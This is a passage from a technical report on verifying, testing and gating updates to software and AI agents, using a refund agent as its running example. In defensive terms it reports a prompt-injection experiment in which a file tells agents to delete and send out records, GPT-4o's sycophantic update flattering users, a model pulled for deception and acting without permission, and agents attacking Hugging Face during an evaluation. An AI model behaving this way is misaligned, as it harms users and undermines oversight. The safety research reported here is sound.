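Regression verification applies the same idea to a change. According to *Verifying Procedural Programs via Constrained Rewriting Induction* (2014), it compares two nearly identical programs, as regression testing does, but analyses whether they are semantically equivalent. Equivalent programs give the same output on every input, so the engineer uses a solver to search for an input on which the two differ.

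For the original cap and the corrected rounding rule, the solver would return something like *r* = 3 and *t* = 20, where the old program pays $3 and the new one pays $5. The versions are not equivalent, but the engineer can still bound the difference by asking the solver for an input on which the new program pays over $5 more than the old one. None exists, and the two programs differ only when *r* is below $5. The company now knows which refunds the change affects without having to define the correct refund.

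#### Why no general procedure exists

No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two always give the same output. For any program *Q*, suppose the old version of a system refuses every request, while the new version runs *Q* for *n* steps on request number *n*, pays if *Q* has finished by then, and refuses otherwise. The two versions agree on every request exactly when *Q* never finishes. A procedure that could always decide whether two versions agree could therefore decide whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

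This result doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) traces the term "regression verification" to Godlin and Strichman, and reports a general belief that proving two closely related programs equivalent is easier in practice than proving one program correct. Unchanged code accounts for much of the difference. If both versions call the same function with the same values, the solver can assume the results are equal without analyzing the function. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) uses language models to help with such proofs by inferring contracts, which state what a function requires and guarantees.

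Many of these methods prove partial equivalence, which means the two versions give the same output whenever both finish. A new version that hangs on every request is partially equivalent to any old one, so the engineer must separately prove that the new version finishes.

### Access policies at AWS

The AWS check described earlier addresses a similar question about access rules by detecting whether an updated policy is more permissive than the old one. Buliani and colleagues explain that the check's engine, Zelkova, uses SMT solving, which combines true-or-false logic with reasoning about things such as numbers and text.

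AWS also developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. A rule might let people read the task lists they own, or forbid interns from creating new ones. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how software can compare two sets of Cedar rules. The software translates each set into a formula, and a solver searches for a combination of a request and data about users and resources where one set allows the request and the other doesn't. If no such combination exists, the two sets authorise exactly the same requests.

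Cedar's designers limited what the language can express to avoid the obstacle created by Turing's result. The translation preserves every real difference without introducing false ones, and a solver can in principle always answer the resulting question. The refund company could gain the same advantage by writing its fixed rules, such as the 30-day limit on returns, in a restricted language and leaving only the other judgements to the agent.

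### Cedar's proofs and random tests

Comparing rules is of little use if the program that applies them has bugs. Cedar's developers therefore wrote the core of the system twice. One version is a simple model in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs about them. The other is the production code, written in Rust. The Lean model has 1,673 lines and its proofs have 5,714, while the production code has 15,693.

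The developers proved several properties of the model, for instance that a single applicable "forbid" rule always blocks a request. They did not prove that the Rust code matches the model, because they judged the tools for verifying Rust too limited. Instead, they generate millions of random rules and requests and compare the model's outputs with those of the Rust code. They also test some properties directly on the Rust code, such as whether printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule.

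| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Writing proofs about the model | 4 |
| Random comparison of model and production code | 10 |
| Random tests of properties of the production code | 11 |

The developers found fewer bugs through proofs, four in all, but one of them was a bug that random testing had missed. Cedar's validator, which checks rules for errors before use, could run forever on certain inputs, and random testing was extremely unlikely to generate such an input. The developers noticed the bug when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes.

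Eight of the 21 bugs that random testing found were in the code that reads and formats rules, for which the developers had no Lean model. Some of the others were mistakes in the model rather than the product. In one case, the model rejected a valid internet address. Without comparing the model with the product, the developers could have proved properties of an incorrect model.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed, including the endless loop. In three cases, the tests never called the relevant part of the program. One bug affected how the production code decides whether a user belongs to a group, which many access rules depend on.

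The number of random tests, like the number of logged requests, can overstate how much was tested. In a typical run of one generator, 35.5% of the conditions it wrote were just "true" or "false", which test almost nothing.

### Replacing an engine that already has customers

AWS had a harder task in replacing the older engine that authorises requests to its cloud services, over a billion times a second. The replacement had to behave exactly like the old engine, even where the old behaviour was undocumented. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how they wrote a specification of the old engine, wrote a faster implementation in the programming language Dafny and proved that the implementation meets the specification. They then translated the verified code into Java.

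If the specification had been wrong, the engineers could have verified an engine that behaved differently for customers than the old one. Tests on generated inputs found 13 differences between an early specification and the old engine. The engineers later ran both engines on live requests, without using the new engine's answers, and found seven more mismatches. All seven came from errors or gaps in the specification, not from the proofs or the tools.

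The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ live requests. If those requests were independent, the rule of three would still allow about one disagreement every four days at a billion requests a second. The proof also covers requests that never occurred during the comparison, but it shows only that the code matches the specification. The evidence that the specification matches the old engine still comes from inspecting the old code and comparing behaviour on a finite set of requests.

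AWS deployed the engine in 2024 without incident, and it makes decisions three times as fast as its predecessor. The project took four years.

#### Repairing proofs after a change

A verified program's proofs must be checked again whenever the code changes. Dafny uses a solver to find much of each proof automatically, and a small, unrelated change can alter the solver's search so that it stops without finding a proof. Chakarov and colleagues report that most changes to their code or tools broke at least one proof, which delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The property was usually still true, but the team had to get the solver to prove it again.

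They cut the number of fragile proof obligations across the project from 41 to 4 by writing out more of the reasoning themselves. The part of the program that handles text grew from 800 lines to 1,200 as a result, of which 1,100 were proof. The extra work may be worthwhile for an engine that protects every AWS customer. A retailer that changes its refund rules every week would do better to write proofs only for a small piece of code that caps refunds and rarely changes.

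### Bugs in verified software

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, 2011) measured how reliable proven software is in practice. The researchers generated random C programs, compared how different compilers translated them, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs over three years. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that its middle stages produce a program that behaves like the original. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no errors in those stages of the kind they found in every other compiler. The faults they did find in CompCert were in its unverified parts and in a processor description that omitted the limit on the size of a number.

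*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate several computers. It found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or make it return wrong results. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. It found none in the verified protocols, although protocol bugs are common in unverified systems.

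Both studies support the value of proof for the part of a system it covers. They also suggest that, after verifying its cap, the refund company should check the code that connects the verified program to the order database. If the database fails to respond and that code substitutes an order total of $999,999, the program will approve almost any refund.

A compiler bug can introduce faults into software that engineers have verified at source level. Usher and colleagues at Imperial College London therefore built two tools that test the Dafny compiler with random programs. Similar tests helped AWS engineers find and fix several bugs in their own Dafny-to-Java translator.

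### Why a language model is harder to verify

All these proofs concern code that people wrote to follow explicit rules. A language model has no such rules to check, and the company often can't state precisely what it wants to prove about the model.

#### "Harmful answer" as a specification

A specification must classify every possible output as allowed or forbidden. Comparing two numbers is enough to check the refund cap, but no similar formula exists for identifying harmful answers. The same message stating the dangerous dose of a painkiller might save one reader's life and help another to self-harm. A company could let a grading model decide which answers are harmful, but the proof would then be about the grader's judgments, including its mistaken ones.

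Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, face the same difficulty with simulated robots. Methods for learning safe behaviour from recorded data usually need a formula that scores how unsafe each step is, and writing that formula is the hard part. Their method uses simpler judgements, such as which of two short clips looks safer, although in the experiments these judgements came from the benchmark's own formula.

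The method then uses 200 verdicts on whole recordings to certify that at most 25% of the recordings it selects for training are unsafe, with an error probability of 10%. It issued this certificate on four of 15 tasks. The trained robots stayed within their safety limits on 12 of the 15 tasks, but Haroon and Fleming stress that the certificate applies to the training set and not to the robots' behaviour, which they only measured.

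#### How far proofs about neural networks scale

Some properties of neural networks are easy to state but hard to prove because the networks are large. In 2017, a solver called Reluplex proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. Later tools handle much larger networks, but mostly for narrow properties, such as that tiny changes to a particular photograph don't change the label the network gives it. Such a proof covers only inputs close to a recorded one.

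To handle larger networks, many methods calculate with ranges instead of exact values. This is fast but loses information. Suppose one unit outputs a number *h* between 0 and 1, and the next layer computes *h* − *h*. The result is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two terms as separate ranges gives the range −1 to 1. These losses build up from layer to layer until the range is too wide to prove anything useful.

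### Provably safe model updates

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) ask in *Provably Safe Model Updates* how far a trained model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can change without making the model worse at what it already does well.

Let θ be the current parameters and *M*(θ, *D*′) the change produced by training on new data *D*′. Let φ measure how badly a model does on an input *x* with correct answer *y*, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A way of updating the model is safe, with limit τ, if for every possible *D*′

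E[φ(θ + *M*(θ, *D*′), *x*, *y*)] ≤ τ

The average, E, is over inputs from the old task, so the definition limits losses on that task and sets no requirement for the new one. An unchanged model counts as safe if it already met the limit.

#### The certified region

The method finds a region of parameter values around θ in which every model meets the limit. For example, suppose a fraud filter has a single parameter *w*, currently 2.5, and refuses a claim when *w* times the customer's number of earlier claims is at least 10. The company has two test cases, a fraudster with six earlier claims and an honest customer with three. The filter handles both correctly as long as 6*w* ≥ 10 and 3*w* < 10, so every value of *w* from 1.7 to 3.3 is acceptable. If training on new data gives *w* = 4, the method moves it back to 3.3.

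A real network has a range for each of its parameters. The method calculates the worst result on each test case if every parameter can vary within its range, and widens the ranges as far as the limit allows. Because this calculation overestimates the possible damage, the ranges may exclude good models but don't include any that break the limit on the test cases.

If the company fixes the region in advance and checks it on fresh cases, the result covers every update inside the region, no matter how many the company tries or how it chooses them. This is an advantage over testing candidates one by one.

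#### What the experiments showed

In one experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small image network on a pair of handwritten digits, then on four more pairs in turn. The method was competitive with established ways to keep a network from forgetting earlier tasks, and it also guaranteed a minimum accuracy on those tasks.

With larger models, the researchers kept most of the network unchanged. For hate-speech detection, they took the frozen numerical outputs of text models from companies including OpenAI and Alibaba, trained one layer on top, and updated only that layer for five further datasets. The updates sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data, but the guarantees for the original data were high enough to be useful.

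The guarantee can also restrict a network too much for it to learn a new task. In one test with digits, a network confined to the basic region reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used a small sample of that task to decide which parameters to leave free. A company often doesn't know what its next update will be for, so it may not have such a sample.

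The method can in principle be applied to a network of any size, but its ranges loosen as networks get deeper, and the early layers may end up effectively frozen. The experiments do not show that it could certify a useful retraining of an entire language model.

#### The part that still comes from a sample

The proof covers every parameter value in the region, but the researchers measure performance on a finite sample of cases. To extend the result to future inputs, they assume that the cases are independent draws from the old task's distribution and add a margin. For an error rate measured on *n* cases, with error probability δ, the margin is

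√(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*))

With 100,000 cases and 95% confidence, this formula gives 0.39 percentage points. Even if every model in the region handled every logged request correctly, the upper bound would be 3,900 wrongful payments a month, compared with 30 under the zero-failure bound. The formula is looser because it also has to hold for error rates far from zero.

The company would also need cases that it had not used to choose the region. Because the limit applies to an average, an update inside the region can still cause negative flips.

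A guarantee that covers only a region around the old parameters does not help when the company replaces the model with a different one. The company then needs a guarantee that does not depend on the model's parameters.

### Proving limits on actions

The company can control what the model is able to do instead of analysing the model. A language model can't send money by itself. It has to call another program to do so, and that program can reject the request.

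AWS sells a gateway of this kind. According to Buliani and colleagues, it intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and checks the request against Cedar rules before the tool acts. They say that neither a manipulated agent nor a bug in its code can bypass the rules. This claim is reasonable for actions that pass through the gateway, but a company would have to establish that the agent has no other way to send a payment.

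*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) takes up that question for a system that can propose changes to its own rules. A checker examined about a million reachable states of a simplified model of the system and found none in which an action went ahead without a permit from the control program. When the developer deliberately broke the model, the checker produced a counterexample, which is good evidence that the check works. The proof covers the program that coordinates the components, but not the learned components.

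Rules about single actions can't always prevent harm that builds up over several steps. For example, looking up an order, changing its delivery status and paying a refund might each be allowed, but together they let an agent justify a refund by changing the status itself.

#### A certificate computed from logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) presents a four-step method for bounding the risk of harm over a whole task.

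1. Engineers reduce each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the order exists" and "the agent has paid before finding the order". Each combination of answers is a state, and some states count as harm.
2. For each state and action, they list every state that could follow, and use the logs to estimate how likely each one is.
3. A program calculates the highest probability of harm that is consistent with those estimates, assuming that the agent always chooses the most dangerous permitted action.
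4. If the result is above the company's limit, the program forbids some actions in some states and calculates again.

Let *V*ₖ(*s*) be the highest risk from state *s* with *k* steps left. It is 1 if harm has already happened and 0 if the agent has stopped and handed over to a person. Otherwise,

*V*ₖ(*s*) = max over permitted actions *a*, max over plausible *q*, of Σ *q*(*s*′) *V*ₖ₋₁(*s*′)

Here *q*(*s*′) is the probability that the next state is *s*′, and "plausible" means close enough to the frequencies in the logs. The program starts with *k* = 0 and works back to the beginning of the task.

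#### Why the certificate can survive a new model

The formula doesn't depend on the model. It assumes the worst choice at every step, so a new model behind the same filter can't do worse than the certificate allows, as long as the certificate's assumptions hold. A certificate based on the old agent's logs can therefore cover its replacement, whereas in most of the methods described so far, evidence about the old agent was of little use for the new one.

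In one experiment, Baheri and Wei built a filter from 4,000 logged episodes of a simple scripted agent working with files. They tested it on three language models, each at two settings. In some episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete records and send them out. Without the filter, between 0% and 84.7% of episodes ended in harm, depending on the agent. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes did, including those with the scripted agent. The largest model completed its task in 55.3% of episodes with or without the filter, while the smallest never completed it at one of its settings.

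The harmful sequences never appeared in the logs. A simpler method gave unseen outcomes zero probability, so it certified that there was no risk and failed every time against an agent trying to cause harm. The certified filter treated an action with too few examples as maximally uncertain and blocked it where that uncertainty could lead to harm.

#### The assumptions about what can happen

The engineers' lists must include every outcome a tool can return, even those that never appear in the logs. If a payment tool can return "paid twice" and nobody listed that outcome, the guarantee fails. Listing extra outcomes keeps the guarantee valid but makes the bound looser. This is a support assumption in the sense used throughout this report, but it rests on the engineers' knowledge of the tools instead of on past records.

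These lists matter more than the frequencies when the company wants a very low failure rate. Suppose the filter covers 20 combinations of state and action, each with two possible outcomes and 10,000 logged examples. At 95% confidence, an outcome that never occurred could still have a probability as high as 1.8%. To bring that limit below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 330 million examples of each combination. If engineers can show from a tool's code that an outcome is impossible, they can leave it off the list without needing any examples to rule it out.

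The method also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. Baheri and Wei test this by checking whether earlier states help to predict the next one. When they removed the fact recording whether the agent had confirmation, the test raised an alarm in four of seven cases. They note that such a test can show the facts are inadequate but can never certify that they are adequate.

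Finally, the environment must respond to an action in the same way whichever model takes it. A file system does, but customers may react differently to a new agent, in which case the logged frequencies would no longer apply. The certificate would be most reliable for the agent's interactions with the order database and the payment system. Giving the agent a new tool would require a new certificate.

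### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a similar structure for AI systems in general. A world model describes how the system and its surroundings behave, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Proof is most attractive for systems in which even one failure would be catastrophic, because no company can collect billions of trials of such a system. A proof could cover situations that have never occurred. It would also give critics a world model and a specification to examine, whereas a good test record gives them little to dispute.

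The main objection is that nobody can prove a world model is accurate. A verifier checks the system against the model, but only observation can show whether the model matches the world. Those observations come from the past, so the problems of sample size and distribution shift apply here too. AWS's engineers found this on a small scale when live requests exposed errors in the specification, even though their proofs were sound. Modelling how people respond to an AI system is far harder than describing an existing program.

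Supporters can reply that the model need not be accurate if it is cautious. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks for a model that includes all relevant future effects and, where feasible, deliberately allows for more than can really happen, but it doesn't require a complete model of the world. The refund cap shows that this can work. Its proof holds whatever the customer writes and whatever amount the agent requests, so it requires no knowledge of how either behaves.

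This reply fails when the specification depends on facts about the world. Suppose the company wants to prove that the agent never pays a customer who lies about a broken parcel. Under a cautious model, any claim could be a lie, so only an agent that refuses every such claim passes. To prove anything about a useful agent, the company has to assume something about how often customers lie or how reliably the evidence exposes them, and it can learn that only from cases.

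Some researchers hope to learn the world model and measure its errors. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work in which a learned model's error can be measured, and proposes agents that refine the model as they act and detect departures from their specifications. This is a sensible way to find a bad model, but using errors measured in past situations to judge the model in future ones still requires an assumption about those future situations.

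*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, includes this approach but says that sound abstractions of physical laws are still hard to construct. It also lists the more limited approach of turning parts of what a model has learned into ordinary code and verifying that code. Its example is a physicist who could program a rule for steering a rocket, but not how they recognise their mother's face. The refund company could move the price cap and the 30-day limit into verified code, but it would still need past cases to judge how well the agent recognises a false claim.

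## Staged release, monitoring and approval rules

The refund company can't learn from past cases what customers are writing this week or how they will react to the new agent. It has to connect the agent to live traffic to find out, and engineers can do this in several ways without exposing every customer to it at once.

### Shadow running

In a shadow run, both the old and new agents receive each live request, but only the old agent's decision takes effect. AWS compared its two authorisation engines this way before switching over. The refund company could shadow all of its roughly 33,333 daily requests without the new agent paying anyone by mistake, as long as that agent's payment tool only records the payments it would have sent.

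Shadow requests are better evidence than logged ones in two respects. They are current, so they include the extra claims that follow a strike at the courier. They also arrive after the developers have finished the agent, so nobody can have tuned it on them. Three days of shadow running would give the company 100,000 such requests. AWS lists skipping shadow running among the common mistakes that teams make when building agents.

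However, the new agent's decisions still aren't carried out, so the company doesn't find out how customers would have responded to them, or whether the claims that only the new agent would have paid were false. A replay has the same limitation.

### Releasing to a small share of customers

In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users first, then widens or withdraws the release depending on the results. If the refund company sends 1% of its traffic to the new agent for one day, the agent will handle about 333 requests. The next table shows what the company could expect to see.

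| True failure rate | Expected wrongful payments in 333 requests | Chance of at least one | Expected wrongful payments in a day at full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.3 | 96% | 333 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.33 | 28% | 33 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | 3% | 3 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |

The small stage works well for a failure rate of 1 in 100, because the company will probably see the problem after about three wrongful payments instead of 333. But an agent that fails on 3 requests in 100,000, the highest rate consistent with a clean replay of the log, has a 99% chance of making no wrongful payments in a day at this stage. Because a live request is no more likely than a logged one to reveal a rare failure, the company would need 100,000 live requests to have a 95% chance of seeing one, which would take 300 days at 1% of traffic.

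Even a common failure can take a while to measure if the old agent has it too. If the old agent fails on 1% of requests and the new one on 1.5%, the new agent has to handle roughly 4,000 requests before the company has a good chance of detecting the difference, which takes 12 days at 1% of traffic. The comparison is fair if the company assigns customers to the two agents at random, because a strike or a holiday then affects both equally.

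A stage has to last longer than failures take to come to light. Suppose the company gives the new agent 1% of traffic on the first day, 10% on the second and all of it from the third, but the courier takes 14 days to investigate a claim. By the end of day 14, the agent has handled about 404,000 requests. If it fails on 1 in 1,000, it has made about 400 wrongful payments before the first investigation is complete.

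A small stage can also hide how customers will adapt. Suppose a fraudster assigned to the new agent finds wording that always produces a payment, and posts it on a forum. Of every 100 people who try it, 99 reach the old agent, which refuses them, so the trick looks useless and nobody spreads it, even though it will work for everyone after the full release.

Companies can also stage a release by limiting who has access at first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model produced new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company paused access while it built new tests and monitoring.

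### Monitoring and rollback

Monitoring continues the search for failures after everyone has the new version. For the refund company, the easiest signals to track are overall figures, such as the share of requests approved and the amount paid each hour. These change within minutes if the agent starts paying everyone, but they are much less sensitive to a change in who gets paid. If the agent pays 100 more false claims and refuses 100 more honest ones, both figures stay about the same.

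Reviewing individual decisions avoids that problem but is slow. At 3 failures per 100,000 requests, the company makes about one wrongful payment a day. If reviewers check 500 random decisions a day, they will find a wrongful payment every 67 days on average. OpenAI acknowledges similar limits in its own monitoring. It says that rare failures may take a long time to detect, monitors may miss misbehaviour, and safeguards that block an action also prevent researchers from learning what the model would have done next.

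When monitoring finds a problem, the company needs a rollback, which restores the previous version. AWS recommends connecting alarms to the release system so that a drop in quality triggers a rollback automatically. It also warns that teams often write a rollback procedure but never rehearse it, then discover during an incident that they lack a permission or that the old prompt no longer matches the current tools. AWS describes the most advanced stage as one where rollback is "provably correct, tested quarterly". Quarterly rehearsals are a good idea, but they don't prove that a rollback is correct.

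A rollback stops further failures but does not reverse the ones that have already happened. When CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file, for example, that did not repair the computers that had already crashed. The refund company can ask a customer to return money, but it can't undo the agent's disclosure of a home address to a stranger. It could hold refunds above $200 for two days so that they can still be cancelled if an alarm goes off, but honest customers would then wait two days longer for those refunds.

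### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Live testing needs an oracle as much as replay does. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company learned this from an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

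OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested individually. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts) generally looked good. The small number of people who tried the new model in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

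OpenAI had to decide whether to release the update when its measurements were good but a few people were uneasy about it. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI judges such tests by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and it had just trained the model partly on ratings. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, adding users would only have measured that approval more precisely.

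The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The rollback restored the earlier model for them but could not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

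OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgement even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try updates early, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline and live tests, and list known limitations with each update.

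At least one later decision is consistent with this. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because in internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to act without permission.

### Safety cases

The refund company now has a clean replay, a proof about its payment program, a shadow run and a rollback plan. It still needs a way to decide whether these together justify releasing the agent. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case for this, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models use safety cases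 to explain why they think those models are safe enough.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system will be safe in the real world. It wants a safety case to be a clear argument that others can check, ideally ending in a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

#### A case for the refund agent

Suppose the company requires a person to approve every refund above $500. It wants to claim that the new agent's wrongful payments will cost at most $15,000 a month on average, or 30 payments of up to $500 each. The argument needs four supporting claims.

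| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes at most 3 wrongful payments per 100,000 requests like those in the log | A clean replay of 100,000 requests | Developers tuned the agent on the log, or reviewers missed false claims |
| The agent can't pay more than $500 on its own | A proof about the payment program | The agent has another way to send money |
| Next month's requests will resemble the log | A week of shadow running and a list of planned launches | A strike, a new market, or customers who adapt to the new agent |
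| The company will stop the agent quickly if losses rise | An alarm on daily losses and a rehearsed rollback | Losses that nobody discovers for weeks |

The replay supports only the first claim, so replaying ten times as many requests would strengthen that claim but not the other three. The weakest claim matters most because the argument needs all four. If an assessor is 95% sure of each claim, the four chances of error could add up to 20%, so confidence in the whole argument could be as low as 80%.

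A safety case can mislead because the people preparing it usually want to conclude that the system is safe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. It found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork and relied on the aircraft's good record instead of doing the analysis that was supposed to test it.

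#### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Systems can cause some harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its results. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

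The documentation would cover how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, and how it contains and monitors the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures, including reviews of the training data, repeated attempts to break out of the test environment, and records that agents can't alter.

The proposal also partly guards against bias in authors who want their run approved. As 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone outside the team would write a dissenting report on weaknesses in the safety case, and the team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. If someone discovered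 a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company would activate a plan to pause every affected run.

These rules specify when approval lapses, as a certificate should. Checks against historical data are a small part of them. thezvi's outline of the proposal lists "backtesting" as one measurement alongside fixed tests, checks on whether the model can detect that it is being tested, and worst-case stress tests. thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because a list of known risks can leave out unknown ones.

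The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. This is better than an internal review, though outsiders will still see only part of the evidence.

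### Approving changes before anyone makes them

When a developer wants to update a system that a regulator has approved, the regulator can require a new application for each update, which discourages repairs as well as risky changes, or it can approve a plan for future changes. The United States approves such plans for medical devices, and the European Union has a similar rule for high-risk AI. Neither rule applies to a retailer's refund agent, but both are examples of what a law can require of a release gate.

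#### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

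Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays and expects to retrain it for new brands of scanner. Its plan would specify that change, the source of the new images, and how the company will keep training and test images apart. It would also set acceptance criteria, for instance that the new version must find at least 95% of fractures on every brand, and describe how the company will inform hospitals and monitor the software in use. If a retrained version misses the criteria, the company must not release it under the plan. The plan would not cover a version that diagnoses tumours.

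Manufacturers can use this route now. The FDA first finalised the guidance in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024), and the current version dates from August 2025. The 2024 version extended the guidance from machine learning to AI-enabled software in general (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). Like other FDA guidance, it consists of recommendations, but the plan the FDA authorises limits what the manufacturer may change without applying again.

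#### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before placing it on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) excludes changes to the system and its performance from this category if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

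Other articles require the provider to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds beforehand, test the system against them, and collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life.

| | FDA change control plan | Article 43(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI-enabled medical devices | High-risk AI systems that keep learning after release |
| Specified in advance | The changes, the method for making and testing them, and their impact | The changes and the measures that keep the system compliant |
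| Tested | Each change, against the plan's acceptance criteria | The system, against metrics and thresholds set beforehand |
| Monitored | Performance in use, as the plan describes | Performance in use, under a monitoring plan |
| Who assesses the plan | The FDA | Often the provider itself |
| Status | In use | In law, but the duties do not apply yet |

The last two rows are the main practical differences. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to see the planned changes before they take effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

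#### Whether a test on past data is enough

For approval, both rules require more than passing a test on past data. The developer must describe the change and set the criteria before testing, so that it cannot choose a test after seeing the results, and it must keep monitoring afterwards.

Within an approved plan, however, a test on old data may be the only check on an update before it reaches users. The X-ray company could test each retrained version on images that hospitals collected years ago. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the images include enough from each brand of scanner, whether the company reuses them for every update, and whether the other assumptions behind any bound computed from a sample hold. The plan lets a regulator ask about these before the first update, but the assumptions may still be false.

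### Systems that keep learning after approval

All the checks described so far assume that customers use the same version the company tested. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the current life of a language model as largely linear, with developers training, freezing, evaluating and then deploying it. A system that learns in use is not frozen, so it can change after it has been evaluated.

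An agent's behaviour can change without new training. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a "learn" stage in which an agent may update its memory, the documents it searches or its decision rules. If the refund agent keeps notes on past claims and consults them before each decision, its behaviour can change every day while its code and model stay the same.

Suppose the notes change the agent enough that each day's version counts as a new one. A day's traffic is 33,333 requests, so even if reviewers find no wrongful payments among them, the 95% bound is 9 per 100,000, three times the bound from the log. That bound also applies only to that day's agent. The next day's agent will have read 33,333 more notes, some possibly prompted by customers trying to influence it.

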